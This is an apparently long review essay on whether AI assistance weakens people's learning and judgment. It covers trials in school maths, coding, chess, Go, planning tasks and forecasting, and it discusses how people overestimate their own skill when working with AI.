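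## What learners fail to acquire when AI does the work

Researchers study whether AI keeps people from learning a skill by teaching them something new, letting a randomly chosen subset practise with AI, and then testing everyone without it. In the trials so far, people who practised with AI usually did worse on the test, at least when the AI gave them answers. But most of these trials lasted an hour or two and used small problems.

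### School maths with two kinds of AI help

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher went over a topic on the board, the students practised on their own, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

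The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had a guided tutor that used the same model. It was given the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes from the teachers, and was instructed to offer hints without revealing the full answer.

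Students with only books scored 28 out of 100 on the practice problems. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the guided tutor by 127%. On the exam, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised with books, or about 27 points against 32. The 95% interval for that difference is wide, from roughly 3% to 30%. Students who had used the guided tutor did about as well on the exam as those with books, so their much higher practice scores did not reflect more learning.

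Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had copied the chatbot's answers during practice without working through the problems. Most students just asked for the answer, and they repeated the chatbot's arithmetic slips, which they should have been able to catch, about as readily as its errors of reasoning. The chatbot gave the right answer only about half the time, so learning wrong methods from it could also explain the lower exam scores. However, while its faulty reasoning lowered scores on the practice problems where it occurred, students did not lose noticeably more on the matching exam problems.

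If so, the guided tutor's hints may have protected students by leaving them something to work out. But the tutor also had the correct solutions, which the chatbot lacked, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the hints. Each exam came straight after the practice, so it is also unclear how much of the difference would have lasted until the end of the year.

### Programmers learning a new library

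*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) gives the full account of the coding trial that Lenharo reports. All the participants already used Python, but none had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and the AI group had a chatbot that could write the full solution to either task. The AI group scored 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the other group. Its score was about a quarter lower, a larger relative loss than the Turkish students'.

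The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot. On the quiz, the gap between the groups was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think participants without AI learned by running into more errors and having to fix them alone. Finding errors is the skill a supervisor of AI-written code needs most, although an error in a few lines is much easier to find than a script missing from a migration plan.

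Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
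| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

Half of these people learned about as much as the group without AI, and the other half learned far less. The groups are very small, and people chose how to use the chatbot. Someone who wants to understand a new library may ask for explanations and also pay more attention to everything else, which could explain some of the difference.

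Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from tools that complete code as they type, or that write it independently, than from a chatbot, because chatbot users have to work out what to ask. A junior engineer who has used autocomplete since her first day would then learn less than the people in this trial. That is plausible but untested. However, autocomplete suggests only a line or two at a time, and an engineer who reads each line may learn more than one who pastes in a whole solution.

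### Asking for answers and asking for hints

Liu and colleagues, whose three experiments involved 1,222 people in all, had the same problem, because participants chose how to use the assistant. In their second fraction experiment, which had an unassisted pretest, they asked the AI group how they had used it. About 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it.

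On the three final problems, the people who had asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. The people who had asked for answers also skipped more problems (13%, against 5% for those who had asked for hints). These results are consistent with answers doing harm and hints doing none, but they don't establish it.

But the people who ignored the AI solved 89%, more than the control group, although neither group had any help from AI. They probably did better because they were more capable or more motivated to begin with. The people who asked for answers may have been less so. Their pretest scores were similar to everyone else's, but the pretest had only three easy problems, too few to reveal much. Liu and colleagues say that this comparison is not necessarily causal.

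Their third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. After exclusions, 168 people answered five questions with or without AI and then three more alone. The AI group got 76% of the final questions right and the control group 89%. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, and by that measure the AI group skipped 8% of the final questions and the control group 1%.

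As with the fractions, much of this gap may reflect reduced effort. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and skills, raises the same caution about tests taken immediately after people lose access to AI. In the fraction experiments, people were paid the same however many problems they solved, so they had little reason to keep trying once the AI was taken away. The Turkish students had grades at stake, so their lower scores are harder to explain by a lack of effort.

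### Puzzles that take several steps

Of these short experiments, the logic-puzzle study comes closest to testing the reasoning needed to judge a plan. Each puzzle had six objects and five rules that together allowed only one order. For example, if the book must come somewhere after the lamp and the lamp can't come first, the solver can infer that the book must be third or later.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 124 people solved puzzles alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three randomly assigned conditions, and then alone again. Two groups could press a button that revealed the correct position of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each press deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. The third group had no button.

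In the final phase, all three groups placed about the same number of objects correctly, but the group that had had cheap help was slower. They averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had never had help and 87 for those who had paid more for it. The slower group may have had less practice at working out the order, or may have got used to taking their time while help was available.

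Nearly everyone improved during the experiment, so it is about how much people learned and not about losing a skill. In Fan's notation, ΔK was positive for most people and perhaps smaller for those with cheap help. To study what affected the gain, the researchers fitted a model in which

expected gain = a + b × initial ability + c × solo share

Solo share is the fraction of time on a puzzle that a person spent working before asking for help, averaged across puzzles. Someone who works alone for 60 seconds, asks for help and finishes 30 seconds later has a solo share of two-thirds on that puzzle. The researchers estimated c at 0.125, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.246, so people who worked alone for a larger share of the time tended to improve more. When they replaced solo share with the number of requests, they found no relationship.

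This suggests that an overseer in training could often ask an AI for help without learning less, if she first tried to solve each problem herself. But the interval nearly includes zero, and although the researchers randomised the cost of help, people chose how long to think before asking.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a game in which players compete to hold the most discs. AI helped people while they had it but gave them no reliable advantage in the rounds they then played alone. Those who scored higher with the AI tended to score lower without it (a correlation of −0.31). The AI may have impeded their learning, or weak players may have followed it more closely and so gained more from it. Players who often explained their reasoning to the AI did better alone than people who had never had help, but they chose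 to use it that way, so the explaining may not have caused the difference.

### Testing people weeks later

Testing people weeks after they last used AI gives better evidence of lasting harm than testing them immediately, because they have had time to recover from the sudden loss of help. Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* describes a trial in which 120 undergraduates studied artificial intelligence, some with ChatGPT and some without. The ChatGPT group remembered less when Barcaui tested them weeks later, according to Dolan's *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory* (2026). Remembering course material is a fairly narrow skill, but an overseer needs to know a good deal about a system to notice what a plan leaves out.

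*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month as they tried to tell real news from fake. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged four headlines with pictures and discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer. They then judged new headlines alone. The chatbot improved their accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the headlines they discussed. But their accuracy on the new headlines was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of this decline came from failing to recognise fake news.

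Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so there is no comparison group to show whether AI use caused the decline over the month. Boredom, or tiredness after a long discussion, could also explain it. People's accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot again, is a better measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points over the month, a change small enough to be due to chance. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the discussions taught people to spot fake news, but much less reason to think that the discussions made them worse at it.

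Two much larger studies suggest that harm can last longer. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues with 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose, but they did worse on closed-book exams and, later, on entrance exams. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths program, covering 3.2 million learning interactions. They concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them.

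Neither study randomly assigned students to use AI. Students who adopted it may have differed from those who did not, and schools changed in many other ways over the ten years, including during the pandemic. Still, the results match those of the Turkish trial, in which students did better on assisted work and worse on exams. This makes it less likely that the short trials measured only a temporary reaction to losing the tool.

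### When suggestions teach

*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes the strongest counterexample, a study of 5,172 customer-support workers whose company introduced an AI that suggested replies during live conversations. Workers with the AI resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the newest and least skilled gained most. When outages stopped the suggestions, workers who had been using them kept some of the improvement.

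This tool was a suggestion interface, and inexperienced workers appear to have learned from it, although the outages are weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Tsipursky's explanation is that a worker who adapts a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and can apply the lesson in the next conversation, whereas a student who copies a solution skips the exercise. No one has tested this explanation directly. Another likely difference is that a new support worker mainly lacks examples of good replies, which the AI supplies, while a maths student mainly lacks practice.

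A randomised experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), also found no sign that using AI harmed people's later performance without it. People with less education kept a modest part of their gains. But the follow-up came immediately and did not test the same skills on a new task, so people may have remembered the AI's work without being able to do similar work themselves.

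### Twelve weeks of chess

Most of these trials could not test whether people had learned to think several moves ahead. A twelve-week chess trial by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani came much closer. The participants were 216 chess club members who had trained for at least a year, and about half were 18 or younger (Glessmer, 2026, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*).

In *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, all players practised against a chess program that matched their level. At important moments, the program alerted them that there was a best move without showing it, and afterwards indicated whether they had found it. The researchers randomly gave some players a button that also revealed the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

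According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, players with a button for requesting AI help improved by 30% over twelve weeks, while players without it improved by 64%. The button helped at first during training games, but the players without it gradually caught up. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* adds that the difference persisted in tests several weeks after the training ended. Players also used the button more over time, from about five requests per game in the first week to 11 in the last.

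Players with the button completed 24% fewer training games, which may explain some of the gap. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have reduced a 64% gain to about 49%, still well above the 30% these players gained. This rough calculation suggests that they also learned less from each game.

The researchers traced the loss to positions that were difficult but within the player's ability. Asking for help with very easy or very hard positions made little difference. If the same is true of code, an engineer loses little by accepting the obvious end of a line, but more by accepting a design choice she could have worked out in ten minutes. This part of the evidence is weaker than the overall comparison, because players chose when to ask for help.

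In the trial, adding answers on demand to an otherwise identical training program roughly halved what people gained from it. This is the best evidence so far that a tool that proposes the next step can keep people from learning a skill that depends on thinking ahead. Both groups received AI guidance, so the trial doesn't show that people learn less with AI than without it.

It is less clear how far the result applies to judging plans in general. A chess player can see every piece on the board, while the engineer has to know that the invoice script exists. Chess players also improve partly by learning to recognise positions, as Chambers's puzzle solvers did with a puzzle they knew. The players with the button may have learned fewer patterns, practised calculating ahead less, or both. An overseer judging an unfamiliar plan would mostly need the practice at calculating ahead.

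## Why people may not notice that their judgment has weakened

If the engineer knew she had become worse at judging plans, she could practise more or ask a colleague to check the next migration. But she and the assistant together produced most of the work she sees, and she may take its quality as a sign of her own ability. When she misjudges a long-term effect, the problem may take months to appear, and by then she may not connect it with her decision.

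### Good results and inflated confidence

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on AI and self-assessment, summarises an experiment in which people used AI to answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. They scored about three points above a benchmark for people without AI, but on average they overestimated their scores by four points. In many studies, the weakest performers overestimate themselves most. That pattern shrank or disappeared among these AI users, so skill at the task no longer protected people much from overconfidence.

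Those people were rating work they had done with AI, and they might have overrated themselves without it too. To notice deskilling, people need to know what they can do alone. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether AI users can predict their own unassisted scores. Researchers could test this simply by asking people who had practised with or without AI to predict their scores just before an unassisted test, then comparing the two groups' prediction errors.

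The closest existing test is in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*. Players in this study played one round of Othello, a disc game, with or without AI help, then two rounds alone. They rated their own success from 1 to 7 after the first round and again after the two rounds alone. Those who had AI help rated themselves higher in the first round (3.14 against 2.01), which was reasonable because they had done better. But they also rated themselves higher after the rounds alone (2.95 against 2.51), when both groups did about as well as each other.

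Some of the extra confidence therefore seems to have outlasted the help. But the players gave these ratings after the games, not as predictions, and a bad first round may have discouraged the people without AI. In both groups, players who held more discs rated themselves higher, and the relationship was about equally strong. One player, who had asked the AI for every move and narrowly won, rated that round 6 but the rounds played alone 1, because a visibly bad result had corrected the player's impression within minutes.

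People may get fewer such corrections than they realise. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants could choose whether to use AI on four simple tasks. They used it more often than people had predicted, although the study found no evidence that it saved time or effort. An engineer may likewise be wrong to believe she still does the easy work herself.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

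In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, experienced software developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. Speed should be easier to judge than foresight, because it can be timed. The 16 developers chose tasks from their own open-source projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to an update on this work (METR, 2026). The developers overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points, according to a later survey report (METR, 2026), so on average they believed it had saved them roughly a fifth of their time.

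METR did not find the slowdown again in its second trial, which began in August 2025 and included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for that reason.

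METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave all participants the same task of making an AI training program run faster. Participants who used Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. This pilot compares two AI models, so it can't show how much faster people are with AI than without it.

Later results also don't show that developers have become better at judging AI's effect. As of May 2026, METR's first trial was the only study it knew of that had compared developers' beliefs with the results of a field experiment on the same people. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers that spring, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates for the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. METR's staff,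 who knew about the earlier misjudgment, gave the lowest estimates of value. METR also inspected public work by two of the people who reported the largest gains and concluded that both had overstated them.

Judging one's speed and judging one's ability to evaluate a plan are different, but both involve estimating what one would have done without the tool. If people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, their feeling that their judgment is intact is weak evidence. Developers who avoid working without AI also lose the most direct way to find out whether their judgment has weakened. One participant in the second trial completed none of the tasks that the researchers had assigned to be done without AI. Avoiding those tasks may be a sensible way to get work done, but it gives the developer no recent experience of working alone.

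### What workers report about their own thinking

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically in 59% of them. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence that the AI could do each task and that they could do it themselves.

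Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking (the coefficient was −0.69, and e^−0.69 is about 0.5), while each extra point of self-confidence was associated with about 30% higher odds. Whether people reported thinking critically was related to how they saw the particular task, but had no reliable relationship with their general trust in AI.

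These results can't show that anyone's thinking has declined. Lee and colleagues surveyed people once, did not test their judgment and made no causal claim. Some participants said they had not thought critically because the task was trivial, such as writing a social media post. The cost-benefit account of planning predicts this, and skipping critical thought may be the right choice for a trivial task.

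Participants also found it hard to describe their own thinking, and sometimes confused putting less effort into a task with putting less into critical thinking, particularly when they liked the AI's answer. In 55% of the examples where the question applied, they said evaluating and checking took less effort with AI. This could mean they checked just as carefully with the AI's help, left the checking to the AI, or checked less.

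Repeating the survey every year would not entirely solve the problem. Suppose the engineer used to search for every script that reads a table before she changed it, and now reads the assistant's summary and runs the tests. She could honestly say in both years that she had thought critically, because her idea of a careful check has changed along with her habits. Conversely, an engineer who learns how AI tools fail may become less confident in her checking while getting better at it.

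### When experience improves judgment

Experience might correct people's judgment even if they can't assess it by introspection. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, examines when this happens. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of intuition, and Klein had studied experts such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions without comparing options. They expected to disagree but largely agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition.

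First, the environment must be regular enough to contain reliable clues about what will happen. Nurses in a newborn unit could sometimes tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, because infection produces early signs. By contrast, when Philip Tetlock studied long-term political forecasts, experts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that such events are too complex for even experienced people to forecast far ahead.

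People also need the chance to learn the clues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler make the same point in *Expertise in Decision Making*, saying that expertise depends on immediate, accurate feedback. A professional can get this feedback on one part of a job but not another. Kahneman and Klein note that financial analysts and psychotherapists may get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, while feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Success with short-term judgments can make them overconfident about the rest, because they can't tell from how certain they feel which kind of judgment they are making.

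The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" learning environments, where feedback teaches people the right lessons, from "wicked" ones, where it misleads them. His best-known example, which Kahneman and Klein retell, is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which hospital patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, without washing his hands between patients. Many of them then fell ill, which seemed to confirm his skill.

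Chess offers quick and reliable feedback, and players in the twelve-week trial learned after each important position whether they had found the best move. Most other experiments on AI and learning also used problems with answers that researchers could score immediately. Engineers usually learn within seconds whether a suggested line of code runs, but may wait months to learn whether a design was wise. An engineer who spends a morning accepting suggestions can therefore get plenty of feedback on individual steps but almost none on the overall plan.

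If engineers rarely got useful feedback on their designs before AI, many of them may never have been very good at judging long-term effects, which is a reason to doubt that AI takes much of that judgment away. But software is far more regular than politics. Deleting a table that a script needs will break the script every time, so engineers can learn to foresee such failures if they find out about them and know which decision caused them.

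### A design choice that fails a year later

Suppose the assistant suggests that the billing program look up the current tax rate whenever somebody opens an old invoice, instead of saving the rate with each invoice. This takes less code and avoids storing the same number thousands of times. The tests pass, and the engineer accepts the suggestion.

A year later, the government changes the tax rate, and customers who open last year's invoices see totals that differ from what they paid. Until then, every correct invoice had seemed to confirm that the design was sound, much as the patients' illness had seemed to confirm the physician's hunches.

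The engineer may never hear about the fault, because a colleague fixes it or she has changed jobs. If she does hear, the tax change or the colleague who entered the new rate may appear to have caused it. The project's history will probably show her name beside the code whether she typed it herself or accepted an AI suggestion, so she can't use it to find out what she was thinking at the time.

If she had designed the feature herself, she would know that the mistake was hers, and she could ask whether she forgot that tax rates change or remembered and decided it didn't matter. If she accepted a suggestion instead, she can also blame the assistant and conclude that a newer model would have avoided the error. She may be right about the model, but she still missed the flaw when she read the suggestion. Unless she remembers how carefully she checked it, she can't tell whether she needs to check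 more often or learn more about billing.

Better tools can hide the decline even if she hears about every failure. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 designs the assistant suggests contain a delayed flaw, and she catches 70% of them, so 30 get through. A few years later, a better assistant produces only 40 flawed designs per 1,000, but she now catches only 40% of them, so 24 get through. That is a fifth fewer failures, even though she has become much worse at catching flaws.

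The company is better off, and she would reasonably conclude from the failures alone that she was doing well. To discover the decline, she would need to know how many flawed suggestions she had received, including those nobody had discovered yet. She would also need to know which of the suggestions she rejected were flawed, but she seldom finds out because nobody builds the designs she rejects.

Colleagues can shorten the wait for feedback by reviewing code before the company uses it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied work records from 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. After firms introduced AI agents, reviews took longer, reviewers made more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. So developers hear about some problems with AI-written code before release, and those who read the comments closely may learn from them. But reviewers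 can comment only on problems they notice, and a reviewer who doesn't think about tax changes will also approve the invoice design.

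## When AI help improves planning and foresight

An engineer may wait a year to learn that her billing design was unsound. An AI system that could evaluate a plan as soon as she made it would shorten that wait. Professional players of the board game Go have had such a system since 2017, and their decisions have improved.

### Go players after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A professional game lasts about 200 moves, so the benefit of an opening move may not appear until much later. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The following year, other developers released free programs that were also stronger than any human, and professionals began to study with them. The rules forbid AI help during official matches, so these matches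 test how well professionals play on their own.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each one, a program called KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the player's chance of winning after either move. The researchers scored the player's move as

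quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

with both win rates in percent. If KataGo's move would give a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the score is 97. Average quality changed little between 1950 and 2016 and then rose sharply.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) measured the change in nearly 25,000 games. Before 2017, the average opening move lowered a player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards, the loss was about 30% smaller. Serious errors, which cut the chance of winning by at least ten percentage points, fell by about a third.

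An AI program graded the moves, so players might have scored better just by imitating AI. But younger players improved more than older ones, and their share of wins against older players also rose, from 53.1% to 58.5%.

Neither study had a group of players who could not use the programs. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) came close by using South Korean players who were doing compulsory military service when the programs came out. These players had little chance to study with the programs, and their moves did not improve. After the free programs appeared, players with access improved by about 0.28 percentage points per move relative to those in the military. Players who served before AlphaGo showed no comparable disadvantage, so military service alone probably does not explain the difference.

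The 2020 study also found that professionals hardly improved in the first year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, when they could see its moves but not how it evaluated them. They improved after late 2017, when new tools showed the estimated chance of winning after each promising move and how play might continue. Players could also enter a different move and see how the program would respond. Shin and colleagues conclude that people learned from the program's reasoning, not just its moves. This is plausible, but the tools also let players analyse their own games as often as they liked, and the extra practice may have mattered as much as seeing the program's reasoning.

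### Judging positions or remembering them

In the 2023 study, Shin and colleagues tested whether players had improved only by memorising the program's usual openings, which would be little help to someone judging an unfamiliar plan. When they removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had recorded before, yet moves 21 to 50 improved as well. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the program's best line.

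These tests make it unlikely that players simply memorised whole openings, but they could still have memorised smaller patterns. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined the first eight moves in each corner. The four most common corner patterns made up about 8% to 13% of those played before 2017 and as much as 37% afterwards. Players also spent less time on these patterns and more on the later game, which is harder to prepare for. A position can therefore be new as a whole even if a player has studied the pattern in every corner.

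This may also explain why the 2023 study by Shin and colleagues found more novelty while Choi and colleagues found less variety. Shin and colleagues measured how soon the sequence of moves across the whole board differed from every previous game, and players can combine a few familiar corner patterns in many new ways. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) examined more than four centuries of games and found that AI had only a modest, short-lived effect on which opening moves players chose.

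Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to explore, and that exploring improved their decisions. Their figures give this only limited support. Before the programs, the first new move in a game scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves at the same stage. Afterwards, new moves improved by 0.52 points more than the others did. This nearly closed the gap, but new moves were still no better on average than familiar ones, scoring about 0.09 points lower.

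Most of the improvement came early in the game. In the 2020 study, players improved over the first 50 moves but not between moves 51 and 140. Choi and colleagues found that younger players gained 0.203 points per move more than older ones over the first 30 moves, but only 0.050 more per move over the first 180. The younger players' extra gain therefore totaled 9.0 points over 180 moves (180 × 0.050), of which 6.1 came in the first 30 (30 × 0.203). The other 150 moves added 2.9 points, or about 0.02 each.

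The engineer reading an unfamiliar migration plan is more like a player in the middle of a game, where the programs helped least. But opening choices have the most distant consequences, and professionals now make better ones without help. They may partly be remembering what the program preferred, though experts in any field use memory to judge plans.

### Teaching people to check the end of a plan first

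In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) used AI to discover a good way of planning and then taught it to people. Participants moved a spider through a web in three steps, gaining or losing money at each stop. The amounts were hidden, but participants could click on any stop to see its amount for $1. The first stop was worth between −$4 and $4, the second between −$8 and $8, and the third between −$48 and $48.

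The choice of first stop could therefore change the total by at most $8, while the last could change it by $96. The researchers calculated that the best strategy was to check the possible final stops first. If one of them held $48, the participant should go there without paying to see anything else.

During training, a computer tutor evaluated each click as people planned. It calculated

loss = value of the best available click − value of the click the person made

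where a click's value is the money a person could expect to end up with, after fees, by planning perfectly from then on. If the best click was worth $30 and the person chose one worth $26, the loss was $4. The tutor converted this loss into a delay during which the person had to wait, and highlighted the click that would have been better.

The researchers randomly assigned other people to practise with no feedback, or with feedback only on the spider's moves, such as "You should have gone left". Everyone then solved new problems without help. The table gives average scores from four of the experiments, on a scale where 0 is the result of choosing a path at random and 100 is the result of the best strategy or a close approximation to it:

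| Test without help | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of problem | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Longer flight-planning problem | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Longer flight-planning problem, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

The flight-planning problem had a different story and five steps instead of three, but the final steps still mattered most. People trained on the spider's web did much better on the flight problem if the tutor had corrected how they planned, and the advantage lasted at least a day. This is strong evidence that AI can teach people to look further ahead, because the researchers assigned the training at random and tested people without the tutor.

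The road trip task was less like the training. People looked up hotel prices and had to finish in a city with an airport, where prices varied most. People who had received feedback on their planning did better than those who had received none. They also did slightly better than people who had received feedback on their moves, but that difference could be due to chance. The group with planning feedback checked an airport city first on 46% of trips, compared with 39% in the other two groups that had practised on the web.

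People learned a particular strategy, checking the end first, and a further experiment suggested that they had trouble telling when to use it. They kept using it even when it gave them no special advantage. The engineer could apply it to the migration plan by starting with Thursday's deletion and asking what would still need the old tables. But the invoice script isn't in the migration plan, whereas people in the experiment could see every stop in the spider's web on the screen.

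An AI can also show people a far-sighted solution. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 177 people who planned eight-move routes through a small network. Some good routes began with a loss of 100 points. Players took turns in chains of eight, and each person watched the previous player's route before planning their own. In half the chains, the second player was an algorithm that could choose routes with early losses. The next person usually did better after watching it, but the benefit soon disappeared because people were less likely to copy routes that began with a large loss.

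People kept a machine's strategy more often in a later experiment. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that, at the end, 9 of 15 groups with machine players were still using a strategy the machines had discovered. Only one of 15 groups without machines found that strategy.

### What support workers could do during outages

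Go players and the people who planned for the spider used AI for training. The study of 5,172 customer-support workers tests whether people also learn from AI suggestions they use to do their work. When technical faults stopped the suggested replies for minutes or hours, the researchers could see how quickly people worked without them.

Workers who had used the AI for a month were hardly faster during an AI outage than before they got it. Those who had used it for three months were noticeably faster. The improvement came from workers who had followed many of the suggestions in their first month, while those who had mostly ignored them did not speed up. This is evidence that accepting suggestions does not always prevent people from learning.

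However, chats were about 15% to 25% shorter during outages than before workers had the AI, but only 10% to 15% shorter when it was working. Switching off a useful tool should not make people faster, so chats during outages were probably easier or different in some other way. Outages were also rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Workers chose how often to follow the suggestions, and those who followed them most may have been more eager to learn.

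The outage results measure only chat length, and a shorter chat does not necessarily solve the customer's problem. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a randomised experiment at the online retailer Alibaba in which an AI assistant shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but did not make customers less likely to come back for more help. The weakest workers gained most, while the best workers received lower ratings and resolved fewer problems. These workers had the AI switched on when their performance was measured, so the experiment cannot show whether the best workers had lost any skill.

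### Forecasting with an AI assistant

Like an overseer, a forecaster has to judge what will happen before anyone can know the answer. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions with an AI assistant available. One group's assistant imitated the methods of superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. A second group's assistant was designed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. A control group had a less advanced model that gave no numerical predictions.

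Participants who used either of the more advanced assistants made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group's. Without one question that had an unusually large influence on the results, the improvement was 41% with the better assistant and 29% with the flawed one.

The deliberately flawed adviser helped a surprising amount, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the experiment did not isolate why. People may have thought harder about the questions, or they may have copied numbers that were still better than their own. Copying is now even more likely to improve a forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system whose forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters on a widely used test. Someone could match that accuracy without exercising any judgment, and the flawed-adviser experiment did not test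 people again without their assistants.

A smaller study looked at how people used the AI. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, asked people to forecast real events on which others were betting money. Participants worked in teams of three, some with AI and some without, but each person entered a separate forecast. For each forecast, Ming calculated

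score = 100 × (p − o)²

where p is the probability the person gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives an 80% chance to an event that happens scores 100 × (0.8 − 1)² = 4. Someone who always says 50% scores 25. Lower scores are better.

| How people worked | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
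| Used the AI to check an earlier guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |

The AI models averaged 5.5 on their own. People who used AI to check a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. According to Ming, they used it to reinforce what they already believed. The most accurate group thought about what could still change the outcome and what the betting odds might not reflect, and relied on the AI for the parts of a question that data could answer.

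Ming sorted people into the three groups only after watching how they worked. Those who reasoned with the AI also scored higher on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and intelligence, so they may have been better forecasters from the start. Overall, the 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, only slightly better than those without it. Ming presents the work as a pilot for a larger study.

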